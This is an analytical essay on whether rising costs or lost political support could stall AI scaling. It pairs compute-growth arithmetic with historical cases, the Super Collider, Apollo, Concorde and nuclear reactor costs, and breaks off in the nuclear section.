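# Could Rising Costs or Lost Political Support Stall AI Scaling?

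## What it would mean for AI scaling to stall

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, which takes more money, chips and electricity. Progress in general-purpose AI has relied heavily on scaling. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to create a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the resources to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

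Growth of fivefold a year can't continue forever. Other costly technologies, such as crewed flights to the Moon and supersonic airliners, stopped advancing because their funders gave up or the public turned against them. If frontier AI stalled for similar reasons, researchers would have more time to work out how to make advanced systems safe, so the question matters not only to investors.

### Why developers expect more computing to give better models

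In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The score for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability: about 0.69 if the model gave it 50%, and about 1.39 if it gave it 25%. The model's loss is the average score over a large body of text, and lower is better. Perplexity, another common measure, is the same quantity on a different scale.

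In 2020 a team mostly at OpenAI measured how loss responds to scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on anywhere from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute grew. The three had to grow together, since raising one while holding another fixed soon brought diminishing returns. For compute, the relation was

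loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Scaling is expensive because the exponent is tiny. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3 or 4%. Cutting the loss by 10% takes about 8 times the compute, a second 10% cut takes about 68 times the original amount, and a third takes more than 550 times.

Such a curve is an observed pattern, and nothing guarantees that it will continue. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from it at the largest sizes they tried, but they noted that performance has to flatten out before loss reaches zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor to the formula and treats the law as a local fit whose slope can vary between experimental settings.

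Spending eight times as much for a 10% improvement in guessing words can be worth it because small reductions in loss have come with large gains in what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, agrees up to a point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but one that leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Loss also predicts particular abilities much less reliably than compute predicts loss. When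 OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

### The growth identity

Growth in training compute has two sources, more money and better value for money:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

Epoch AI puts the growth in the cost of training at 3.5× a year and the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49× a year. Multiplied together they give 5.2×, close to the fivefold growth it observes directly. (The periods differ a little: the chip figure starts in 2023, and improvement came in spurts, almost flat until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as a new generation of chips took over.)

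Developers also find better methods, which get the same result from less computing. This is algorithmic progress, and with it comes the quantity that matters most for capability:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the last term from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, though halving times from 5 to 14 months are plausible. It also found that added compute contributed more than better methods over the period.

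Suppose spending on the largest training runs stops growing. Each equal gain takes the same multiple of effective compute, so we can use these figures to calculate how long developers would need to make the progress that now takes one year. The last column of the table shows the results.

| Case | Spending | Computing per dollar | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Time for one year's progress at the recent pace |
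|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 3.5× | 1.49× | 2.8× | about 15× a year | 1 year |
| Spending frozen, algorithms unaffected | 1× | 1.49× | 2.8× | about 4.2× a year | just under 2 years |
| Spending frozen, algorithms slow in step with compute | 1× | 1.49× | 1.3× | about 1.9× a year | just over 4 years |

Researchers disagree about the gap between the two frozen cases. Finding better methods requires experiments, which need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending on experimental compute alone, with ideas possibly getting harder to find as the field matures. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of capability, and the table's bottom row follows the same logic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason not to treat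 the algorithmic term as a constant independent of compute. In its experiments, the efficiency gained from better methods depended on the scale of training, and at 2023 levels of compute, the switch to the transformer, the design that language models now use, accounted for 72% of the measured gain. Such progress comes in rare jumps, so an average of 2.8× a year hides long stretches of minor refinement.

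Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their model assumes research labour, human or artificial, is not the real bottleneck. If it is, AI systems could improve AI without many more chips. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this has already happened. METR, which evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations quite uncertain.

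### Slowdown, stall and plateau

People use "stall" for several different events. In a slowdown, computing power or capability keeps growing, but more slowly. In a stall, growth in the computing used for frontier AI stops or nearly stops. In a plateau, the best models stop improving, or nearly stop, for years. Other sources don't use these words consistently. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) calls one of its four scenarios "Progress Stalls", but according to a summary published by The Northlines, frontier capabilities remain largely unchanged in that scenario, which makes it a plateau as defined here.

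In a forecast by Epoch AI, scaling slows but continues, because larger projects take longer. Renting a few chips takes almost no time, building a large data centre takes a year or two, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year between planning a project and seeing what it earns. A trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend implies.

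A freeze in spending would take time to affect the models. Chips last for years, and purchases have grown so quickly that most of the world's stock is recent. New AI computing power has been growing about 2.5× a year. If buyers held their budgets at the present level while chips kept improving, one more year of purchases would still nearly double the stock. A company can also move chips from other work into training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that the frontier companies' compute growth probably has to slow around the end of this decade, but that there is no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly when it does.

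Recent history offers a partial test of what a stall would mean. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). Headlines in late 2024 had already declared scaling dead. The newsletter Transformer later attributed the pause to two temporary causes. First, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a pretraining run that kept to the old scaling trend would have tied up about half of them for three months. Second, reinforcement learning offered comparable gains for far less compute. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it.

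AI models kept improving. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Pretraining progress then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the test dataset behind it is small.

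This episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one use of computing stalled. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year throughout, and much of the increase went into the newer kind of training and into experiments. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to isolate the gains that don't come from better pretraining, using 19 models whose weights anyone can download. With the quality of pretraining held fixed, these models improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall. That is substantial, but their developers could spend more on the later stages of training, which a company with a frozen budget could not do.

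AI progress could also plateau while funding continues. Loss might approach its lowest possible value, or further reductions in loss might stop producing useful abilities. xAI's Grok 4 was a small sign of this. According to Transformer, it had more pretraining than any other model of its time but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

### Three brakes

Cost is the most obvious way for scaling to stop. At 3.5× a year, the cost of a leading training run rises tenfold in under two years. Scaling hits a cost wall when the next step up costs more than anyone will pay. This can happen long before anyone runs out of money, if the expected return looks too small. Epoch AI argues that, because returns are so uncertain, investors will fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, look at the results and decide again, rather than fund a thousandfold expansion at once. They could refuse to continue at any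 of these stages.

Political withdrawal happens when governments or voters end the funding, permits or tolerance that a technology needs. Private companies fund most frontier AI, so a parliament cannot cancel it by cutting a budget, but it can refuse a grid connection or restrict what companies may train. Developers might also hold themselves back. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Such limits would slow scaling by choice, and if governments enforced them, the result would be hard to distinguish from political withdrawal.

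Consolidation, a field's narrowing to a few firms, suppliers or facilities, is the least straightforward of the three. A few rich survivors may keep spending when many smaller firms could not, but the whole field then depends on their decisions and on any single factory or supplier they share. The survivors also can't outgrow the world's supply of compute indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share stood at 20% and their computing grew a third faster than the world's, they would hold about 80% within five years, after which they could grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

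### Four questions for the historical cases

Earlier technologies met all three brakes, with very different results. Four questions make the cases comparable with one another and with AI:

1. Who paid? A treasury, a regulated utility and a company spending its own profits respond to different pressures.
2. Who could refuse? A project that needs a fresh vote or a new loan every year is easier to stop than one whose funding is settled in advance.
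3. What came back to the payer? Revenue can sustain a technology after its original backers lose interest. Prestige and knowledge do so less reliably, since the payer cannot reinvest them.
4. Did another country or firm carry on? If one did, the original sponsor lost its lead and the technology kept advancing.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level that the best closed models had reached on tests of hacking skill six or seven months earlier. If the leading American companies stopped scaling, their nearest followers would soon catch up, though they would need the same chips and money to go further.

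### Where frontier AI stands in December 2026

AI scaling is not currently stalled. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But doubts about financing and public support have also grown. AI investment now absorbs most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies leading the construction, and Epoch AI cautioned in May that this investment is not guaranteed to keep growing rapidly beyond 2026.

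## Particle colliders and Apollo: public programmes that lost their funding

For most of the twentieth century, particle physics advanced much as frontier AI does now. Physicists made discoveries by building machines of higher and higher energy. Each record-breaking machine tended to cost more than the last, even though better engineering kept lowering the price of a unit of energy. Governments then became less willing to pay. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after contractors had built about a fifth of it, and the energy of the best machines has risen slowly since. The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, by contrast lost its funding after it had done what its sponsors wanted.

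### The Super Collider's rising price

A collider smashes together two beams of particles travelling in opposite directions, and detectors record what comes out. Higher energies let physicists make heavier particles. The Super Collider, about 30 miles south of Dallas, was designed to collide protons at 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), more than 20 times the energy of any earlier American machine. It needed a tunnel 54 miles around and about 10,000 superconducting magnets, which work only at temperatures near absolute zero.

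The Department of Energy proposed the Super Collider to Congress in 1987 at a price of $5.3 billion. *Looking Back* (1993), an appraisal by the American Institute of Physics, reports that a senior department official insisted in 1989 that the department would build the machine for $5.9 billion or not at all. By January 1991 the estimate was $8.25 billion. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) that the firm in charge of general construction was 19% behind schedule and 51% over budget. On that trend, the firm's bill would exceed the planned $1.25 billion by about $630 million, though the department objected that trends so early in the work were unreliable. The main contractor, an association of universities, still had no working system for tracking cost and schedule about four years after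 signing a contract that required one.

Some of the increase came from the way Congress funded the Super Collider. It voted money one year at a time, and for 1992 and 1993 it provided 16% less than the department had requested. Delay was expensive because many costs continued when the work slowed. The department estimated that finishing a year late would add about $400 million.

A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the whole $400 million went on standing costs such as salaries and contractors' overheads (in reality some of it was inflation). The 1993 plan was to spend $650 million of federal money, which would have left $250 million for building. Congress provided $517 million, which would have left $117 million. The 20% budget cut would then have reduced the year's progress by more than half, and the unfinished work would have moved into later years, which would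 have had their own standing costs.

In January 1993 the outgoing energy secretary proposed that Congress appropriate all the remaining federal money for the SSC, about $5.5 billion, at once. The new Clinton administration instead stretched out construction to reduce the yearly bill. AIP's *New GAO Report Examines SSC Cost and Benefits* (1993) reports that in June the auditors expected the total to exceed $11 billion and calculated that the stretch-out would add at least another $1.6 billion. They warned that if the yearly limits continued after 1997, the cost might rise indefinitely and the project might never be completed. Spending less each year raised the total cost, and opponents repeatedly cited the rising cost as a reason to stop.

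In October the House of Representatives voted 282 to 143 to end the project, and the Senate agreed. Contractors had dug 11 of the 54 miles of tunnel. Taxpayers had spent about $2 billion, and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*, the termination bill set aside a further $640 million to begin the shutdown.

### Why Congress gave up

Cost alone may not explain the Super Collider's cancellation, because two projects of the period had similar troubles and survived. *Tunnel Visions* (Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, 2015) reports that the estimated cost of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, grew from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. That is an increase of more than 50%, while the Super Collider's price had doubled. The International Space Station was expected to cost more than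 three times as much as the LHC, its price was still rising, and its scientific purpose was rather weak, according to *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (Giudice, 2011). It survived in the House by a single vote.

Political pressure to reduce the deficit led Congress to look for spending to cut. In 1993 it also ended subsidies for honey and wool, and a Super Collider spokesman admitted that the project had become a symbol of deficit reduction. Many newly elected House members had campaigned on spending cuts, and 81 of the 113 who voted opposed the collider. But even without any of the new members' votes, the House would have rejected it by roughly 200 to 110.

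The end of the Cold War also weakened the case for funding the collider. Giudice, a physicist at CERN, argues that national prestige had helped win political support for large scientific projects, and that this motive faded when the Soviet Union collapsed. But the space station survived the same change, so this can't be the whole explanation either. AIP judged that the station supported far more jobs than the collider, spread over more of the country. The collider's spokesman likewise said that the project was big enough to be visible but too small for its jobs to protect it. Giudice thinks that agreements with foreign countries also helped the station.

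The Super Collider had few such agreements. Its budget relied on $1.7 billion from abroad, but by early 1993 the Department of Energy was confident of only about $400 million. The choice to build alone was partly deliberate. Riordan and colleagues write that American physicists saw a European threat to their lead, and that this tipped the decision towards a national project. The LHC, by contrast, had money from more than 20 nations when CERN's Council approved it in 1996.

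Management problems did real damage, though it is hard to judge how much they contributed to the cancellation. Wolfgang Panofsky, a former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, considered bureaucracy the main cause. He complained that outside oversight was so intense that the laboratory discouraged technically necessary changes to control costs. Riordan and colleagues describe clashes between physicists and engineers from the defence industry, whereas one experienced physicist, Lyn Evans, ran the LHC from start to finish. But Evans also had an easier funder, because CERN answers to a Council of member states that usually works by consensus. The Council dealt with a large overrun that emerged in 2001, and no parliament could summon Evans to testify or threaten each year to end the project.

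The yearly funding vote therefore looks more important than any single complaint. High costs, a recession and poor bookkeeping gave members of Congress reasons to vote no, and few of them had voters who would be hurt by the cancellation. This inference rests on one cancellation and two imperfect comparisons.

Riordan and colleagues believe that a smaller project, either a 20 TeV collider or a billion-dollar extension of the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson long before the LHC did in 2012. Nobody can test this, and a smaller machine might still have been cancelled. *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020) lists a 6 TeV proton collider among the flagship projects that ended in the early 1990s. But a smaller request would have been closer to what Congress was used to paying for.

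### Sixty years of exponential growth

Physicists track the progress of their machines on a Livingston plot, which has energy on a logarithmic scale and time along the bottom. Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, use it to compare every kind of machine by its equivalent beam energy. This is the energy that a single beam would need to produce the same collision by hitting a stationary target:

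equivalent beam energy ≈ (collision energy)² ÷ (2 × rest energy of a proton)

For the LHC, with a design energy of 14 TeV and a proton rest energy of about 0.00094 TeV, the result is roughly 100,000 TeV. Measured this way, the best machines improved by a factor of about 33 per decade from 1930 to the late 1980s. Because the formula squares the collision energy, that is a little under sixfold per decade in collision energy. Colliders improved faster for a time, with collision energy growing tenfold a decade on average until about the mid-1990s, according to Shiltsev (2017), *Considerations on Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC*.

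Palmer and Gallardo attribute the trillionfold growth between 1930 and the LHC equally to higher spending and new ideas. Spending rose a millionfold, from a few thousand dollars to a few billion, and new ideas contributed another factor of a million. AI's recent growth divides in a similar way between higher spending and better technology.

Engineers also cut the cost per unit of collision energy. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) compares CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which started up in 1959, with the LHC. In 2008 prices, the Proton Synchrotron cost about 60 million Swiss francs to build per billion electronvolts of collision energy, and the LHC cost 0.3 million. Despite this 200-fold drop, the LHC still cost over 4 billion francs because it was designed to reach 14,000 billion electronvolts.

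The scientific return from colliders grew much more slowly than their energy. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* points out that known particle masses are spread fairly evenly along a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold rise in energy therefore brings about as many new particles within reach as the last, so exponential growth in energy produced only steady progress in physics. AI developers see a similar pattern when they add computing power.

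Palmer and Gallardo note that the Super Collider, had it opened on schedule, would have been a decade ahead of the trend in collision energy. The LHC was meant to return the field to that trend by 2005, but its first high-energy collisions came in March 2010, at half the design energy. It is due to run until 2041. Unless a higher-energy collider starts before then, the record collision energy will have risen from 7 TeV to at most 14 TeV in three decades, whereas the old trend of tenfold growth per decade would have multiplied it by a thousand.

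### What the world can afford

*High energy particle colliders* (2012) attributes the slowdown to the growing size, complexity and cost of the machines. In 2014 Burton Richter, who had helped to build the first colliders in the 1950s, warned of "a danger that we will price ourselves out of the market". His paper *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?* (2014) described the linear electron collider then under discussion as probably the first and last of its type. It would be affordable, but a successor would need much higher energy, which the same technology could not deliver at a tolerable price.

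The most explicit attempt to locate the limit is by Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*. Shiltsev, an accelerator physicist at Fermilab, took the costs of 17 large facilities, some built and others only carefully costed, and fitted a formula with three terms:

total cost ≈ 2 × √(tunnel length ÷ 10 km) + β × √(energy ÷ 1 TeV) + 2 × √(electric power ÷ 100 MW)

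The formula gives the cost in billions of 2014 dollars. The coefficient β is 1 for ordinary magnets, 2 for superconducting magnets, 8 for ordinary accelerating cavities and 10 for superconducting ones. The formula comes within about 30% of the known costs. It assumes a new site with nothing to reuse, and American accounting, which includes research, management and reserves. European estimates for a comparable project are 2 to 2.5 times lower because they leave out most of these items.

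| Machine | Tunnels, energy and power | Tunnels and buildings | Magnets | Power supply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, if built from scratch | 40 km, 14 TeV, 150 MW | $4bn | $7.5bn | $2.5bn | $14bn |
| Super Collider | 87 km, 40 TeV, 100 MW | $5.9bn | $12.6bn | $2bn | $20.5bn |
| Proposed 100 TeV proton collider | 100 km, 100 TeV, 400 MW | $6.3bn | $20bn | $4bn | $30.3bn |

Because of the square roots, larger colliders cost less per unit of energy. The 100 TeV collider would have seven times the LHC's energy at little more than twice the cost. But AI developers pay roughly seven times as much for seven times as much computing, until chips improve.

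Even with the discount, the next step is unaffordable. Shiltsev assumed that the world budget for particle physics research would stay flat at about $3 billion a year. If physicists could spend no more than a third of it on one new machine over about ten years, they could afford around $10 billion. That limit rests on a political judgement, and it would change if governments changed their minds. But cheaper magnets alone didn't keep the trend going because the money had stopped growing, so all further growth had to come from better technology.

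Shiltsev also calculated that a 100 TeV machine about 10 km long, using about 100 MW, would restore the old pace and stay under the ceiling if β were about 0.6, a little over half the figure for ordinary magnets. Accelerating particles on waves in plasma could in principle deliver enough energy in that distance, but in 2014 it cost at least 30 to 100 times too much.

### One laboratory at the frontier

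After 1993, collider work at the highest energies became concentrated in Europe. Shiltsev counted seven colliders in operation in 2016, down from nine two decades earlier, and only the LHC was moving to higher energies. Consolidation helped the LHC survive because CERN could reuse an existing tunnel and older accelerators and share the cost among many countries. It also made further progress to higher energies depend on what one laboratory's members decide to do next.

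CERN's Council has chosen the electron–positron Future Circular Collider (FCC-ee) as its preferred successor to the LHC. The FCC-ee would produce large numbers of Higgs bosons for precise study, at collision energies far below the LHC's. CERN (2026) announced that its management would work out a funding plan with member states, other countries and the European Union, so that the Council can decide on the project by 2028. A stronger proton collider might later reuse the tunnel.

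The machine would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, or roughly €16 billion (WinFuture, *Nachfolger des LHC*, 2026). In 2014, Shiltsev's formula put an early version at $10.4 billion, give or take $3 billion, while the machine's proposers suggested 5.5 to 7.5 billion francs. Inflation accounts for only part of the difference. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) describes the science as settled and the funding as still undecided.

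No other country is about to take over. China has a rival design, the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC), but left it out of its current five-year plan. If CERN's members also decline to fund a new collider, there may be no large one under construction when the LHC closes.

### Apollo: withdrawal after success

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Giudice reports that Congress approved the project almost unanimously, at an estimated cost of $20 billion to $40 billion. Apollo cost about $25 billion, within that estimate, so an overrun can't explain why it lost its funding.

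NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and had fallen to a little over 2% by 1969, the year of the first Moon landing. By the mid-1970s it was about 1%, and in recent years it has been below half a percent. Some of the early fall was natural, since the agency had finished building its launch pads, factories and test stands, but the cuts went further. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, although it had already ordered the rockets, and two complete sets of Saturn V stages never flew. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

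Kennedy's goal of landing astronauts on the Moon could be achieved only once. After the first landing, each further one brought more science but less prestige, and Congress had funded Apollo for prestige. The Soviet Union never sent anyone to the Moon, so the United States also had no rival to keep up with.

After the last Apollo crew left the Moon, no astronauts flew there again for more than 53 years, until the Artemis II mission went round it in 2026 without landing. NASA could not resume where Apollo had stopped, because it needed a new rocket, capsule and landers. A stall in AI scaling, by contrast, would leave existing capabilities in place, because a trained model is a computer file that costs almost nothing to keep.

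The return to the Moon is still incomplete. In February 2026 NASA turned the next mission, Artemis III, into a test flight in Earth orbit, where a crew will practise docking with the commercial landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reported in October that officials expect a launch in mid-2027. NASA hopes to land people in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that the agency won't choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until testing makes the choice obvious. In September the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, told staff that Artemis III was about three months late and called a summer launch the best case. Sauers (2026), in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, adds that the redesign has sidelined Gateway, a planned space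 station in lunar orbit, in favour of a base on the surface. Political support has returned, but the plans still change from year to year.

### The four questions

| Question | Super Collider | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The US government, with up to $1 billion from Texas and little from abroad | The US government |
| Who could refuse? | Congress, every year | Congress, every year |
| What came back to the payer? | Jobs in a few states, and the promise of knowledge a decade later | Prestige, most of it from the first landing, and jobs in many states |
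| Did anyone carry on? | Yes. CERN built a weaker machine and found the Higgs boson | No, for more than 53 years |

Both programmes depended on Congress, which could cut their funding in any annual budget, and neither earned money that could replace it. Spreading jobs widely protected the space station but didn't save Apollo's last landings, so it is at best a partial defence. Frontier AI developers have more sources of money and sell a product, but they also have to persuade someone to pay for each larger step. Delay hurts them too, as it did the Super Collider, because a half-built data centre runs up interest and wages while it waits for power or chips, and its equipment becomes dated.

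The two cases differ in whether anyone else continued the work. After the Super Collider was cancelled, Europe carried on with a less powerful machine, and CERN made the discovery that Americans had hoped to make. Nobody took Apollo's place, because the only serious competitor had dropped out. Several well-funded competitors in at least two countries are now developing AI, so its situation looks more like that of particle physics in 1993 than that of the Moon race in 1972.

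We can't use the Super Collider and Apollo to estimate how often expensive technologies stall, because anyone looking for examples of lost funding will find them first. A fair count would include expensive programmes that kept going, such as the space station and the LHC, and others whose past funding troubles are now forgotten. With only two cancellations, we also can't separate the effects of causes that occurred together. Neither programme had paying customers, so they offer little guidance on how long a company will keep funding a technology with disappointing sales.

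## Supersonic airliners and nuclear power: products that cost too much or met resistance

Unlike the Super Collider and Apollo, supersonic airliners and nuclear reactors had paying customers. Airlines bought aircraft to sell seats, and utilities bought reactors to sell electricity, so both cases are closer to frontier AI. Supersonic passenger flight ended in 2003. Nuclear power became a large industry, but reactor construction then almost stopped in the United States and western Europe while it continued in Asia.

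### The trouble with flying faster than sound

An aircraft moving faster than sound creates shock waves, which add greatly to its drag. Engineers estimate how far it can fly with the Breguet equation:

range = speed × (lift ÷ drag) ÷ (fuel burned per hour per unit of thrust) × ln(weight at the start ÷ weight at the end)

Concorde, the British-French airliner, cruised at twice the speed of sound, about 2.4 times as fast as an early Boeing 747. But its lift-to-drag ratio was only about 0.4 times the 747's, and its engines burned about 1.9 times as much fuel for the same thrust. Concorde could therefore fly only about half as far (2.4 × 0.4 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.5) as a 747 that burned the same share of its weight in fuel. It could carry 100 people across the North Atlantic but could not cross the Pacific without stopping. The 747, which entered service in 1970, carried more than three times as many passengers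 and burned less than half as much fuel per passenger.

The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom, which follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, along a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by having military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. According to Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, surveys of this kind led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The ban left ocean routes, many of which were too long for Concorde.

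### Congress ends the American project

Boeing would not pay by itself to develop a supersonic transport (SST), so the federal government agreed to cover most of the cost. According to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, airlines ordered 122 of the aircraft, but Boeing's first design, with wings that swung back for high speed, proved too heavy and complex. The cost also rose, and environmental groups objected to the noise and to possible damage to the ozone layer.

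On 3 December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to end funding for the supersonic airliner. Negotiators from the two chambers restored the money and the House agreed, but the Senate blocked the compromise, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). Congress eventually funded the project until the end of March 1971, with a separate vote to follow. President Nixon wanted $290 million more. On 18 March the House refused, by 14 votes in The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* and by 11 in later accounts. The Senate also refused within a week, 51 to 46. A brief attempt to revive the project failed in May, and in July the House voted 307 to 99 for funds to close it down (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 144*).

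Such narrow votes can't tell us whether cost or opposition mattered more. Concorde is a partial test, because its sponsors carried on despite both.

### Concorde: two governments that couldn't easily stop

Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde in 1962, when they expected it to cost about £70 million. At Britain's request, the treaty included heavy penalties for withdrawing. Two years later, a new British government wanted to cancel the project but found that it could not do so cheaply. By 1976 the programme had cost between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion, and inflation explained only part of the increase.

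The manufacturers had forecast sales of about 350. Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines whose decision other carriers were watching, gave up their options in January 1973. The American ban took effect a few months later, though airlines had expected it, and the oil crisis that autumn made an aircraft that burned so much fuel even less attractive. Only the state-owned British and French airlines took any. They took 14, some at token prices.

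The Concorde programme cost more than £100 million per aircraft when spread over 14 aircraft, while each sold for about £23 million. Spread over 350, it would have cost £4 million to £6 million per aircraft. The cost of designing the first Concorde made the programme unaffordable because so few customers shared that cost. Frontier models have a similar cost structure, with a large training cost before the first sale and a small cost for each extra user, but a developer can sell the same model to millions of people.

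Once taxpayers had absorbed the development cost, British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde for years. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and flights resumed in November 2001, during the slump in air travel that followed the September 11 attacks. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003 because of low passenger numbers and rising maintenance bills, and no one replaced it. NASA had studied a successor with American manufacturers during the 1990s, but the work ended in 1999 without an aircraft. Airline passengers have since flown no faster than they could on ordinary jets in the 1970s, so in this case consolidation to a single model ended with the loss of supersonic passenger travel.

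In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the overland ban and set noise limits instead. The FAA proposed such a rule on 30 June 2026 (Revell 2026, *'Lightning speed'*), and the administration wants the noise threshold settled by mid-2027 (King 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). NASA is testing an aircraft whose shape turns the boom into a quiet thump (Rowe 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). The start-up Boom Supersonic hopes to sell a new airliner but has so far flown only a small test aircraft. The proposed rule would open overland routes, but airlines would still have to pay for the extra fuel.

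### What a reactor costs

Analysts usually compare reactors by overnight cost, the price per kilowatt of capacity excluding interest, as if the plant were built overnight. The American figures below are overnight costs from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008). The French figures include interest and come from Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012). A 1998 franc was worth about 17 US cents.

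| Reactors | Cost per kilowatt | Compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|
| **United States**, begun 1966–67 | $1,279 (2006 dollars) | 1.0 |
| Begun 1968–69 | $2,180 | 1.7 |
| Begun 1970–71 | $2,889 | 2.3 |
| Begun 1972–73 | $3,882 | 3.0 |
| Begun 1974–75 | $4,817 | 3.8 |
| Begun 1976–77 | $4,377 | 3.4 |
| **France**, first series, built 1971–79 | 4,900 francs (1998) | 1.0 |
| Second series, 1974–85 | 5,500 francs | 1.1 |
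| Third series, 1976–87 | 6,500 francs | 1.3 |
| First larger series, 1977–86 | 6,900 francs | 1.4 |
| Larger series with more French parts, 1979–93 | 8,400 francs | 1.7 |
| New French design, 1984–99 | 11,000–13,300 francs | 2.2–2.7 |

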